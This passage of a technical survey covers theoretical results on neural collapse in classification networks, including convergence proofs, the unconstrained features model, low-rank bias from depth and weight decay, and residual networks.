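Its convergence theorem is weaker. If the total loss over the training set ever falls below log 2, every limit of the direction of (W, H) is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the max-margin problem, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. In a convex problem, such a point would be a global minimum, but the constraints here contain products of W and H, so it could be a saddle. The loss condition is also demanding, since for 50,000 training images it requires an average loss below 0.000014, half the loss that the CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues reached after 4,000 epochs.

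The paper gives an example of a KKT point that has not collapsed, with four classes and one example per class. The weight rows are (1, −1, 0, 0) and its opposite for the first two classes, and (0, 0, 1, −1) and its opposite for the other two. Each feature vector equals the weight row of its class, and the four vectors are the corners of a square. Every example is classified correctly with a margin of 2, whereas a simplex with the same total size would have a margin of 8/3. At the square, the gradient is parallel to W and H, so gradient flow enlarges the square without turning it into a simplex.

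The researchers then proved that from every such point there is a direction that lowers the loss without changing the total size of W and H, so the square is a saddle if that size is held constant. They concluded that gradient descent avoids these points and finds only collapsed solutions. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, consider the question still open because the theorem guarantees convergence only to some KKT point. The theorem also does not rule out a path staying near a saddle for an extremely long time.

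### Hadamard initialisation

Garrod and colleagues proved that training with cross-entropy and no penalties converges to collapse from a special family of starting points. Cross-entropy is hard to analyze because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, usually changes the singular vectors of the score matrix, so every entry of W and H has to be followed at once. Garrod and colleagues avoided this by taking the initial singular vectors from a Sylvester–Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows, built by repeated doubling. The softmax preserves these singular vectors, so only K − 1 singular values change during training.

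The result assumes free features, balanced data, no biases and a number of classes that is a power of two. It also requires W and H to start with these singular vectors and with matching, positive singular values. Even under these assumptions, the path has no closed formula, because the equations for the K − 1 singular values remain coupled.

With four classes, the three remaining values a_1, a_2 and a_3 have a simple meaning. Each is the strength with which the scores separate one of the three ways of splitting four classes into two pairs. In rescaled units, the gap between the correct score and a wrong one is twice the sum of the strengths of the two splits that separate those classes:

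2(a_1 + a_3), 2(a_2 + a_3), 2(a_1 + a_2).

The class means form a simplex if all three strengths are equal, and the square if one is zero and the other two are equal.

The growth rate of each strength, relative to its size, is proportional to the sum of e^{−gap} over the two gaps that contain it. A weak strength belongs to the smaller gaps, so it grows faster in relative terms and catches up. Garrod and colleagues turned this idea into a proof for every power of two. They divided each strength by the total and measured how far the resulting proportions are from equal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. Its rate of change is a positive factor times

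Σ_{i,j} (x_i − x_j)(e^{−x_i} − e^{−x_j}),

where x_1, …, x_{K−1} are the gaps. Each term is negative unless x_i = x_j, so the divergence falls until all the gaps are equal, which happens only at a simplex.

Convergence can still take too long to matter. Suppose the four classes start close to a square, with strengths 1, 1 and 0.001. By the time the two large strengths reach 10, more than ten million units of rescaled time have passed and the loss per example is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The third strength is still less than 1% of the others, so the class means form almost exactly a square. This happens because all the growth rates fall exponentially as the scores grow.

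Progress towards collapse need not be steady either. With two or four classes, the squared distance of the proportions from equality always falls. Garrod and colleagues proved that with eight or more classes, it can rise for some starting points. In their simulation of eight classes, with four strengths starting at 1 and three at 0.001, the distance fell briefly and then rose for the rest of the run, although it must eventually fall to zero.

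Ordinary initializations seem to avoid these detours. Garrod and colleagues proved that when W and H start with tiny random Gaussian entries and the feature dimension is large, early training moves the score matrix close to a simplex pattern. Mixon and colleagues found the same early growth with MSE. In simulations with four classes, random and Hadamard initializations both converged to collapse. They matched less closely with 16 classes, so the theorem is a less reliable guide to random initializations when there are more classes.

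### Known rates of convergence

*Linear Convergence Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves a rate of convergence, which the theorems about strict saddles do not give. It shows that gradient descent converges linearly to a collapsed solution, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof uses an error bound, an inequality that limits the distance to a solution by the size of the gradient. Such a bound cannot hold at a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the solution is still some distance away, so the result covers the approach to the solution but not any time spent near saddles.

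| Setting | Quantity | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, no penalties, start in the invariant subspace (Mixon and colleagues) | Distance of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ from √n | e^{−2√n t} |
| MSE, central path with rescaling (Han and colleagues) | Scatter relative to class separation, 1/ω² | t^{−1/2} |
| MSE, central path with penalties (Tirer and colleagues) | Tr Σ_W | e^{−2λ_H t} or faster |
| Gradient descent with free features (Wang and colleagues) | Distance to a collapsed solution | Constant factor per step |
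| Cross-entropy, fixed features, no penalties (Soudry and colleagues) | Distance from the max-margin direction | 1/log t |

The time units differ between rows, so only the shapes of the rates are comparable. Garrod and colleagues give no convergence rate but show that the singular values change exponentially more slowly as their total size grows. MSE avoids this slowdown because its minimum lies at finite weights, and penalties have the same effect on cross-entropy. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that NC1 fell faster with MSE, and it may be why Rupa's network collapsed only after a switch from cross-entropy to MSE.

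## Proofs that include the network and its data

The unconstrained features model treats feature vectors as free variables, but in an actual network they are a function h(x) of the input x, and training tends to move the features of similar inputs together. The data therefore affect whether any setting of the weights gives collapsed features and whether gradient descent finds one.

### When a shallow network can collapse

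Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases and inputs with D coordinates. The features are the outputs of the units, so coordinate j of h(x) is max(0, ⟨u_j, x⟩), where u_j holds the input weights of unit j. Such features cannot be negative. The best collapsed arrangement of non-negative features has perpendicular class means of equal length, and subtracting the global mean turns these into a simplex ETF. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so each unit responds to at most one class. A unit that responds to class c must satisfy

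⟨u, x⟩ = 1 for every example x of class c,  ⟨u, x⟩ ≤ 0 for every other example,

where 1 stands for any fixed positive output.

Suppose the first class consists of the points (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the second class of their negatives. The weight vector u = (1/3, 1/3) gives 1 on the first class and −1 on the second, and −u does the reverse, so this network can collapse the data completely. If we add (3, 3) to the first class and (−3, −3) to the second, the same u gives 2 at (3, 3), and no other vector gives 1 at all three points of the first class. The network can still classify all six points correctly, but it cannot collapse them. Extra hidden units do not help, because each one has to meet the same condition on its own.

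Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, worked out when conditions of this kind have a solution for ReLU networks with two or three layers, under both cross-entropy and MSE. Their objective penalises the features instead of the hidden-layer weights. Under this objective, no network can reach a lower loss than free features can, so any weights that produce the best collapsed features are a global minimum. With ordinary weight decay this argument would fail, since the required u might be so long that a less collapsed solution has a lower regularised loss.

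For two-layer networks, Hong and Ling found that whether collapse occurs depends on the input dimension, the sample size and the signal-to-noise ratio of the data (how far apart the classes are compared with the scatter within them), and not on the network's width. Dimension and sample size matter because each class imposes n equations on the D coordinates of u. For inputs in general position, these equations have no solution when n is larger than D. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 values per image, so a two-layer ReLU network should not be able to collapse it exactly. If all Kn inputs are linearly independent, a solution exists for any labels, including random ones. STL-10, with 5,000 labelled images of 27,648 values each, can fall in this range. Between these two cases, the equations have solutions, and collapse depends on whether a solution also satisfies the inequalities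 for the other classes, which is easier when the classes are well separated.

A third layer removes most of this dependence. Hong and Ling proved that a three-layer network collapses at its global minima if its first layer is wide enough. The first layer can then map the inputs to linearly independent vectors, which reduces the problem for the next layer to the easy case. Such a network can collapse the six points in the plane.

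Hong and Ling showed that a network can collapse and still generalise badly if the signal-to-noise ratio is too low. Their theorems describe only global minima, so a separate argument is needed to show that gradient descent reaches them.

### Wide networks that end in linear layers

Very wide networks are easier to analyse, but their features can stay almost fixed during training. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) compares two infinite-width limits of a shallow network, one with random hidden weights and one trained by gradient descent in which the weights barely move from their starting values. For two classes of one-dimensional Gaussian data, the expected NC1 value was nearly the same in both limits. Gradient descent in that regime therefore adds almost no collapse to what the random network already has, and a proof that training causes NC1 needs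 a mechanism that changes the features more.

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem in which that force is weight decay. The network has any number of nonlinear layers followed by at least two linear ones, and it is trained with MSE loss and weight decay on all the weights. Let V be the weight matrix of the second-to-last layer, so that h = Vg, where g is the output of the layer below, and the scores are Wh.

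When the training error is small, Wh is close to the one-hot label y. The part of h in the span of the rows of W must then be close to W†y, which is the same for every example of a class. A small training error does not constrain the part of h perpendicular to the rows, where Xu and Liu saw the scatter rise in their ResNet.

If the two linear layers are balanced, meaning that WᵀW = VVᵀ, the columns of V span the same space as the rows of W. Since h = Vg, every feature vector lies in that space and has no part perpendicular to it, so NC1 follows. Jacot and colleagues proved an approximate version, in which the trace ratio Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B goes to zero as the training error and the imbalance between the layers go to zero.

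Weight decay produces the balance. Under gradient flow, the loss changes WᵀW and VVᵀ by exactly the same amount, so its contribution to their difference cancels and only the penalty is left:

d/dt (WᵀW − VVᵀ) = −2λ(WᵀW − VVᵀ).

With λ = 0.001, the imbalance halves about every 350 units of time.

To show that gradient descent also reaches a small training error, Jacot and colleagues needed strong assumptions about the nonlinear part. The first hidden layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, and from the second layer on, no layer may be wider than the one before it. For CIFAR-10, the first layer would need at least 50,000 units and so about 154 million weights, roughly fourteen times as many as an entire 18-layer ResNet. The slope of the activation function must stay above a positive constant, which allows a smoothed leaky ReLU but excludes ReLU itself. The starting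 weights must be small in the second layer and large elsewhere, and both the penalty and the learning rate must be small.

The theorem depends on the inputs through the smallest singular value of the matrix of first-layer outputs at the start of training. If the dataset contains the same photograph twice with different labels, two columns of that matrix are equal, so the singular value is zero and the theorem does not apply. Models with free features get this case wrong because they let the two copies have different features.

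Training then has two phases. The loss first falls exponentially to a value of order λ, in a time that grows only like log(1/λ). Balancing takes much longer, a time of order 1/λ, and NC1 is guaranteed only once it finishes. This fits experiments, where collapse continues in a terminal phase after the network has fitted its data. The proof doesn't show that weight decay is necessary, and collapse measures have also fallen in networks trained without it.

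### Why NC2 and NC3 need more

Balanced layers and zero training error do not make the class means perpendicular. For that, the non-zero singular values of W must all be nearly equal. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest, which equals 1 in the ideal case. If the network ends in L₂ balanced linear layers whose product has ratio κ₀, then W has

κ = κ₀^(1/L₂).

When κ₀ is 100, κ is 10 with two linear layers, 2.5 with five and 1.26 with twenty. If κ₀ stays bounded as more linear layers are added, κ approaches 1, the class means become perpendicular and equally long, and the weight rows line up with them. As in the idealised MSE model without a bias, NC2 then holds for the centred means, but the 2020 measure of NC3 still has a fixed error.

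The difficulty is bounding κ₀, and Jacot and colleagues found two conditions that are each sufficient. One is that the network is at or near a global minimum of the penalised loss, where uneven singular values in the linear part would make the weight norm too large. The other is that the network fits its data and is stable under gradient descent with a large learning rate. Gradient descent with step size η is stable only where the largest curvature of the loss is below about 2/η, and very uneven singular values in the linear part make the curvature large. The singular values must therefore be reasonably even, at least from some layer onwards.

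Neither condition completes a proof about training. The theorem for gradient descent guarantees a loss of order λ, which is weaker than near-optimality. It also requires a small learning rate, whereas the stability condition is restrictive only when the learning rate is large. The evidence that training with a large learning rate settles at the edge of stability comes from experiments and from proofs for simple models.

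Their experiments are consistent with this division. They added one to six linear layers to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and one to five to a fully connected network on MNIST. Adding more linear layers clearly improved NC2 in the last layer but hardly affected NC1. Runs with a single linear layer also reached NC1, so collapse probably does not require two linear layers, even though the proof does. When the researchers deepened the nonlinear part instead, some of its layers used the ReLU less and became more balanced, which may explain how ordinary networks come to behave as if they had extra linear layers.

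### Small loss and small gradient

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, removed the balance condition for a three-layer network. The first hidden layer is infinitely wide, in a limit called the mean-field regime, in which a probability distribution over units replaces the list of individual units. Unlike in the kernel limits, the units can move far enough to learn new features. A unit has input weights u and an output vector a with d coordinates, and the features and scores are

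h(x) = average over units of a σ(⟨u, x⟩),  z = γWh(x),

where σ is a smooth bounded activation such as tanh and γ is a constant multiplier. The loss is MSE with weight decay, and the training dynamics include a little random noise.

The central theorem applies to any point where the training loss and the gradient for the first two layers are small, regardless of the path training took to reach it. A unit's output vector a affects the scores only through Wa, so the gradient of the loss with respect to a is a combination of the rows of W. The gradient of the penalty is λa. Where the two gradients cancel, a must also be a combination of the rows of W, and so must every feature vector, because h(x) is an average of such vectors. The noise adds another term to the equation for a, but the contribution of that term to h(x) averages to zero over the units. Because the loss is small, h must then be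 close to W†y/γ, which is the same for all examples of a class. This gives NC1, with an error that depends on the loss, the gradient and the penalty.

Wu and Mondelli also proved that, if γ is large enough and the penalty small enough, noisy gradient flow brings the NC1 measure, here the scatter within classes as a share of the total, below any chosen level. It stays there at all late times except for a set of finite total length. The theorem assumes only that every input has length at most one and that some coordinate is non-zero in every example and has a different value in each. It assumes nothing about the labels, so it covers random labels as well.

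With 10,000 training examples, and every other constant in the bound set to one, the theorem would need a weight decay below 10⁻²⁵. The paper's experiments used 10⁻⁴. In one, a network learned MNIST digits regrouped into three classes with its last layer frozen. In the other, a network classified groups of CIFAR-100 images from the features of a pretrained ResNet50. Both networks ended far from balanced, yet the NC1 measure fell along with the loss and the gradient. This is good evidence that balance can lead to NC1 but isn't required for it.

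Another theorem connects collapse on the training set with performance on new data. It assumes the data are well separated, meaning that for some τ > 0, each class has a vector û with ⟨û, x⟩ ≥ τ on that class and ⟨û, x⟩ < −τ on all others. Training begins by finding the best first two layers with W fixed, then trains all layers together. With N = Kn examples, the test error is then at most of order log(N)/√N with high probability, and NC1 eventually falls below the chosen level.

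Both conclusions hold, but neither is derived from the other. The bound on the test error applies throughout the second stage, before NC1 has to hold, and it comes from limits on the complexity of the trained network. A linear classifier with no hidden layer could satisfy the data condition.

### Gradient flow on orthogonally separable data

The proofs by Jacot and colleagues and by Wu and Mondelli use MSE and weight decay. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) used neither in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*. They studied a two-layer ReLU network under gradient flow, with cross-entropy for three or more classes and the logistic or exponential loss for two. However, they assumed a strong condition on the data, orthogonal separability. Any two inputs from the same class must form an angle smaller than 90 degrees, and any two from different classes an angle larger than 90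 degrees, with some margin in both cases.

The six points (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 3) and their negatives meet the condition. Three classes in the plane also meet it if their central directions are 120 degrees apart and every input lies less than 15 degrees from its class's direction. Four classes in the plane cannot meet it, because at most D + 1 vectors in D dimensions can all form obtuse angles with one another. Raw photographs also fail, because pixel values are never negative, so no two images form an obtuse angle. After Min and colleagues subtracted the average image, the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2 approximately met the condition.

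The proof has two stages. Training starts from very small weights, and while they stay small, they mostly change direction. Each unit either turns towards the average input of one class or becomes inactive on all the data. Orthogonal separability then ensures that a unit aligned with one class is active on all of that class and on none of the others, so features of different classes are perpendicular after a finite time. From then on, the loss splits into a separate problem for each class, in which the active units behave like a linear network. Min and colleagues extended to cross-entropy with several classes an earlier result that two-layer linear networks trained in this way converge to weights of rank one, pointing in a max-margin direction.

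In the limit, relative to the overall size of the weights, an input x of class c has the feature vector

h(x) = s_c ⟨v_c, x⟩ φ_c.

Here v_c is the unit vector that maximises the smallest ⟨v, x⟩ over the examples of class c, s_c is a positive scale, and the unit vectors φ_c are perpendicular to one another. All the features of a class lie on one line, but they can have different lengths. For the six points, v_c is (1, 1)/√2 for the first class, and (3, 3) has a feature vector twice as long as those of the other two points.

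This is weaker than NC1. The limiting features of each class lie on a line, but their trace ratio is 1/4, higher than the 1/6 of the raw inputs. Free features would collapse to points of equal length for any inputs. The other properties also depend on the data here. The class means are perpendicular, but the centred means form a simplex only if the means have equal lengths. The weight rows are proportional to s_cφ_c minus the average of these vectors over the classes. They match the centred class means, as NC3 requires, only if the average of ⟨v_c, x⟩ is the same for every class.

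Scaling all feature vectors to the same length would turn the collapse onto lines into NC1. In a related experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the final layer of an 18-layer ResNet with a two-layer ReLU classifier and normalised the length of its input vectors. This significantly strengthened the collapse onto lines on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained the two-layer network alone on three MNIST digits. Three principal components reproduced its features with a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the raw images.

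With more than two classes, the theorem also requires every unit to start out roughly aligned with one class and the data to satisfy a tighter inequality. For three equally spaced classes of equal-length inputs in the plane, this inequality reduces the permitted spread around each class's direction from 15 degrees to just under 5. Min and colleagues believe the tighter condition is an artefact of the proof.

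### What remains unproved

| Result | Network | Loss and penalty | Data | Proved | Minima or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Ling, two layers | ReLU, any sufficient width | Cross-entropy or MSE, penalty on features | Enough dimensions and signal for the sample size | Collapse onto perpendicular class means | Global minima |
| Hong and Ling, three layers | ReLU, wide first layer | Same | General | Same | Global minima |
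| Jacot and colleagues, NC1 | Wide first layer, at least two final linear layers | MSE, weight decay | Linearly independent first-layer outputs | NC1 | Training |
| Jacot and colleagues, NC2 and NC3 | Same, with many linear layers | Same | Same labels fitted almost exactly | Perpendicular class means, aligned weights | Near-optimal or stable solutions |
| Wu and Mondelli | Three layers, infinitely wide first layer | MSE, weight decay and noise | Distinct inputs; well separated for low test error | NC1 | Points with small loss and gradient; training |
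| Min and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | Cross-entropy, no penalty | Orthogonally separable | Collapse onto perpendicular lines; NC3 if classes are alike | Training |

None of these theorems proves that training an ordinary image classifier produces any of the four properties. Such a classifier is a ReLU network of moderate width with a single linear layer at the end, trained with cross-entropy on photographs.

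NC1 is the closest to being proved. Both results that derive it from training use MSE loss and networks with no activation function between the features and the last layer. Wu and Mondelli list a nonlinearity between the last two layers as an open case. NC2 and NC3 are further from being proved, because the available proofs assume either a nearly optimal solution or data that few real datasets resemble. Theorems about very deep ResNets and transformers cover more realistic designs, but they too describe global minima.

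None of the four papers separately proves that training produces NC4. On the training examples, NC4 follows from NC1 and zero training error, but for new inputs it depends on NC2 and NC3, whose proofs are missing.

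## Deeper networks and the low-rank objection

The model with free features penalises one weight matrix and the features that enter it, but ordinary weight decay acts on every layer. Researchers have therefore studied models with several penalised layers on top of free features. In these models, the solutions that minimise the loss still satisfy NC1 but often do not satisfy NC2.

### Several layers on free features

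Tirer and Bruna extended the model to two weight layers in 2022, and Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, extended it to any number. The deep unconstrained features model passes the matrix H of free feature vectors through L weight matrices:

Z = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W_1 H))).

Here Z holds the scores and σ is the ReLU. The objective is the MSE between Z and the one-hot labels, plus a penalty on H and on each weight matrix. With L = 1 this is the ordinary model. The model has no biases, so the collapsed class means are perpendicular, as in the single-layer MSE model.

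Tirer and Bruna's theorem for L = 2 covers any number of classes, but it assumes that at the optimum the ReLU leaves the sum of the features' singular values unchanged. Súkeník and colleagues point out that this property fails for some matrices and that Tirer and Bruna observed it only in experiments.

The 2023 theorem drops the assumption but covers only two classes. With penalty strengths λ_H and λ_1, …, λ_L, it requires

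n λ_H λ_1 ⋯ λ_L < (L−1)^{L−1} / (2^{L+1} L^{2L}).

Below the threshold, every global minimum has NC1 at every layer. After each ReLU, the two class means are perpendicular and equally long, and from the second weight matrix on, every row is either zero or parallel to a class mean. Above the threshold, the only minimum has all weights and features equal to zero. The condition is mild, since the threshold for L = 3 is about 0.0003, while 5,000 examples per class and penalties of 5×10⁻⁴ give a product of about 3×10⁻¹⁰.

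The proof fixes the singular values of the features at each layer and finds the smallest-norm weights that produce them, working backwards from the last layer. With two classes, the total loss splits into two identical problems, one for each singular value. Each problem has only one minimum, so the two singular values must be equal, which makes the class means perpendicular and equally long.

Two classes cannot test NC2, however, because it always holds for them.

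The researchers also checked whether a real network can supply the features that the model treats as free. They trained a small deep model until it collapsed, froze its weight layers and attached them to an untrained 20-layer ResNet. Collapse disappeared because the ResNet's random features had replaced the free ones. Training the ResNet on CIFAR-10 restored the collapse.

### Why many penalised layers favour low rank

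The result changes with more classes. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that weight decay on many layers favors low-rank features, which span few dimensions. A simplex of K class means spans K − 1 dimensions, so preserving it through each layer incurs a larger weight-decay penalty.

The cost is easiest to derive with linear layers and cross-entropy, the case that Garrod and Keating (2024) analysed in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. Suppose every matrix has the same penalty strength λ. A singular value s of the score matrix Z is then a product of L + 1 factors, one from H and one from each weight matrix. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the cheapest way to produce Z costs

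(λ/2)(L+1) Σ_i s_i^{2/(L+1)}.

With L = 1, the penalty is λ times the sum of the singular values, as in the single-layer theory. As L grows, s^{2/(L+1)} approaches 1 for every non-zero s, so the penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of non-zero singular values. Cross-entropy requires only that the correct class have the highest score, which is possible in fewer than K − 1 dimensions.

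Garrod and Keating compared the simplex with an arrangement that puts the classes into pairs. Each pair has its own axis, with one class mean at each end. In the paired arrangement, an example scores α for its own class, −α for the partner class and 0 for the rest. In the simplex, the correct score exceeds every other score by α. In the paired arrangement, the gap is also α for K − 2 wrong classes but 2α for the partner, so the cross-entropy is slightly lower.

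For the penalty, the simplex has K − 1 singular values of α√n and the pairs have K/2 of 2α√n. Leaving out the common factor, the costs are

K − 1 for the simplex and (K/2) · 2^{2/(L+1)} for the pairs.

The pairs have a smaller regularization penalty when L = 2 and K is at least 6, or when L is at least 3 and K is at least 4. The table covers ten classes with five examples per class and λ = 2⁻¹⁰, settings that Garrod and Keating used in an experiment with L = 2. The last two columns give the total loss at the best α for each arrangement.

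| Weight layers L | Penalty factor, simplex | Penalty factor, pairs | Lowest loss, simplex | Lowest loss, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.140 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 0.077 | 0.061 |

The paired arrangement violates only NC2. It has no scatter within classes, its weight rows are parallel to the class means, and the means have equal lengths, so the nearest-mean rule holds. But the cosines between class means are −1 for partners and 0 for all other pairs, instead of the −1/9 that NC2 requires. With four classes, the arrangement is the square, which is only a saddle point in the single-layer model.

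Dang and colleagues had stated a theorem that the simplex is optimal at any depth for linear layers trained with cross-entropy. Garrod and Keating trace the contradiction to a lower bound in the proof that treats the singular values as free to vary, although a simplex forces them to be equal.

Even fewer dimensions than the pairs use can be enough. Two suffice for any number of classes, because if the class means are different points on a circle, each has its largest inner product with itself. Garrod and Keating proved that if λ shrinks faster than 1/L, all but at most two singular values of the best score matrix become negligible relative to the matrix's size as L grows.

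### The objection with ReLU layers

With MSE and only linear layers, low rank does not help, because the scores must have rank K to match K perpendicular label vectors. This fits the experiments of Jacot and colleagues, in which extra linear layers improved NC2. A ReLU before the last layer can raise the rank, so the layers before it can have low rank while the scores still have rank K.

Súkeník and colleagues built their counterexample from a graph. For ten classes, the graph has five points, and each class corresponds to one of the ten pairs of points. In the middle layers, each class mean has five distinct coordinates, one per point. The coordinates for the class's own two points are positive, and the others are zero. These features have rank 5, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged because no coordinate is negative.

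In the last hidden layer, each unit corresponds to one class. Before the ReLU, the unit's value is negative for its own class, zero for the six classes that share one point with that class, and positive for the three that share none. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which raises the rank from 5 to 10, so the last layer can fit the labels.

After suitable rescaling, the losses of the collapsed solution and the graph solution differ only in a penalty factor. For L = 4 and ten classes, the factor is 10 for the collapsed solution and at most 8.8 for the graph solution. With 45 classes, the factors are 45 and 31.6. The researchers proved that the graph solution has lower loss whenever L is at least 4 and K at least 6, or L is 3 and K at least 10. In their experiments, solutions with lower loss than the collapsed one appeared with as few as three classes for L = 4 and seven for L = 3.

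For ten classes, each centred class mean in the last hidden layer has a cosine of −0.43 with three other means and 0.05 with the remaining six, whereas NC2 requires −0.11 with all nine. NC1 still holds at every global minimum of the model, meaning that all the examples of a class have the same features in the last hidden layer. Otherwise, two global minima would have identical weights but differ in the features of a single example, and the gradient for W_L could not be zero at both.

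Gradient descent finds low-rank solutions in practice. In the deep model with L = 4 and ten classes, the hidden class means had ranks between 5 and 8, whereas collapse would give rank 10. A 20-layer ResNet with four fully connected layers on top, trained on CIFAR-10 with penalties on the features and those four layers, reached ranks of 5 or 6. With ordinary weight decay and five fully connected layers on top, the third of these layers had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. NC1 held in all these experiments.

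But the runs with ordinary weight decay used strengths of 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST, which are 160 and 80 times the 2020 setting for small datasets. On CIFAR-10, the researchers needed strong weight decay to lower the rank at all. The objection therefore establishes that the simplex need not be optimal, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained with typical settings.

### Why training still reaches the simplex

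If another arrangement has a lower loss than neural collapse, we need another explanation for how often neural collapse occurs. Garrod and Keating offer several partial explanations for the linear model with cross-entropy.

When λ is small, the model has collapsed solutions where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Gradient descent can settle at these solutions, unlike at the strict saddles of the single-layer model. Moving to a better solution would also reduce the loss only slightly, since the loss of every arrangement that classifies the data correctly tends to zero as λ does.

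Many settings of the weights produce the same scores, and the researchers compared the dimension of this set for collapsed and low-rank solutions. The ratio of the collapsed dimension to the low-rank one rises with the width and tends to (K−1)/r, where r is the rank of the low-rank solution. This limit is 1.8 for the ten-class pairs. In simulations with ten runs per setting, collapse became more frequent as the network widened or λ fell.

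The dimension count is only suggestive. A larger set of solutions need not attract more starting points, and the argument does not account for where training begins. Garrod and Keating call it a heuristic and expect a full explanation to come from the dynamics of training.

### Depth without weight decay

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied those dynamics in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, using the same linear model trained with cross-entropy but no penalties. They found that depth alone makes the simplex suboptimal, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

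Without penalties, training favours the direction with the largest margin for a given weight norm. If H and every weight matrix are scaled to Frobenius norm one and each has r equal nonzero singular values, those values are 1/√r, and the product of the L + 1 matrices has norm r^{−L/2}. The product is therefore larger when the rank is lower. A simplex separates the class means by wider angles, but a low-rank arrangement can compensate with longer score vectors.

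For ten classes with one example each, the margins are as follows:

| Weight layers L | Simplex | Five opposite pairs | Ten points on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |

The simplex is best with one layer, the pairs with three and the circle with five. In the limit of infinite depth, evenly spaced points on a circle are the best arrangement among solutions that satisfy NC1 and have features of equal length and a positive semidefinite score matrix. The same arrangement, called a softmax code, is optimal for a single layer whose features have only two dimensions. The simplex remains a local optimum at every depth, so gradient flow can reach different arrangements depending on where it starts.

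The researchers followed the training path from the Hadamard initialisation, from which Garrod and colleagues had proved that the single-layer model always reaches the simplex. Near the start, each singular value a of the scores grows at a rate proportional to a^{2L/(L+1)}. With L = 3, a singular value twice as large as another grows about 1.4 times as fast relative to its size, so early differences widen. The simplex direction becomes stable only when the sum of the rescaled singular values exceeds (K−1)(L−1)/(L+1), which is 7.5 for 16 classes and L = 3. By then, training may already be moving towards a low-rank arrangement.

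Wide networks avoid much of this effect. As in the single-layer model, small random starting weights and a large width make the first change in the scores close to a simplex pattern. The singular values therefore start out nearly equal, so training has only small differences to widen. This is a better explanation than the dimension count because it describes how training proceeds from an ordinary starting point.

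The researchers tested the predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet followed by fully connected ReLU layers. With L = 1, the effective rank of the average scores was about 9, as collapse requires. It fell as they added layers of width 50, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose when they widened a three-layer stack.

### Residual connections

Most of the 2020 networks had shortcuts, and the deep models above have none. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) showed that shortcuts can restore the simplex. In a plain network, every layer adds to the regularization penalty even if it passes the features on unchanged, and the penalty is larger when the features span more dimensions. A residual block adds its output to its input, so it can pass on any arrangement with all its weights at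 zero, without adding to the penalty.

With residual connections, changing the features also requires only small weights. Suppose a chain of 100 single weights has to multiply its input by e² ≈ 7.4. In a plain chain, each weight is e^{0.02} and the squares sum to about 104. In a residual chain, each block multiplies by 1 + x with weight x ≈ 0.02, and the squares sum to only 0.04. The residual sum shrinks like 1/L as the number of blocks L grows.

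The proof extends this idea to whole datasets. The total penalty on the blocks approaches zero as depth increases, leaving only the loss and the penalty on the last layer. The LayerNorm steps between blocks centre and rescale each feature vector, which fixes its length. The problem then reduces to a single-layer model with free features of fixed length, whose minima have NC1, NC2 and NC3.

The theorem states that, for networks of depth L, every global minimum of the regularised loss is approximately collapsed, with an error of order 1/√L up to logarithmic factors. It covers ResNets and transformers trained with cross-entropy or MSE. The data must be balanced, identical inputs must have the same label, and the regularisation must exclude the biases and the first layer. For MSE without a bias, the class means are perpendicular.

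The theorem holds for constant weight decay when each block, or each fully connected part of a transformer block, has one weight matrix. With two matrices, each block in the one-dimensional example multiplies its input by 1 + x², and the squares of the weights sum to about 4 at any depth. The theorem then requires the weight decay on the blocks to fall faster than 1/log L while the weight decay on the last layer stays fixed. Constant weight decay is not enough in general, because there is a dataset on which it prevents collapse. Each block of a standard 18-layer ResNet contains two convolutions, so the stronger, constant-decay version of the theorem does not cover ordinary training.

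The proof also requires impractically deep networks. Its construction moves one training example at a time, each with its own group of blocks, so CIFAR-10 would need at least 50,000 blocks. The experiments suggest that far fewer are enough. They used ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks, trained for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB (a set of film reviews), with five random seeds per setting. The measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 improved with depth, roughly as a power of the number of blocks. For networks with two matrices per block, the researchers divided the weight decay by the number of blocks, as the theory suggests.

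### Collapse in earlier layers

The deep models also predict NC1 in layers before the last hidden layer, and measurements broadly agree. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on 1,000 MNIST digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, and the layer before it collapsed later and less strongly. They called this pattern cascading collapse, but observed it in only one preliminary experiment.

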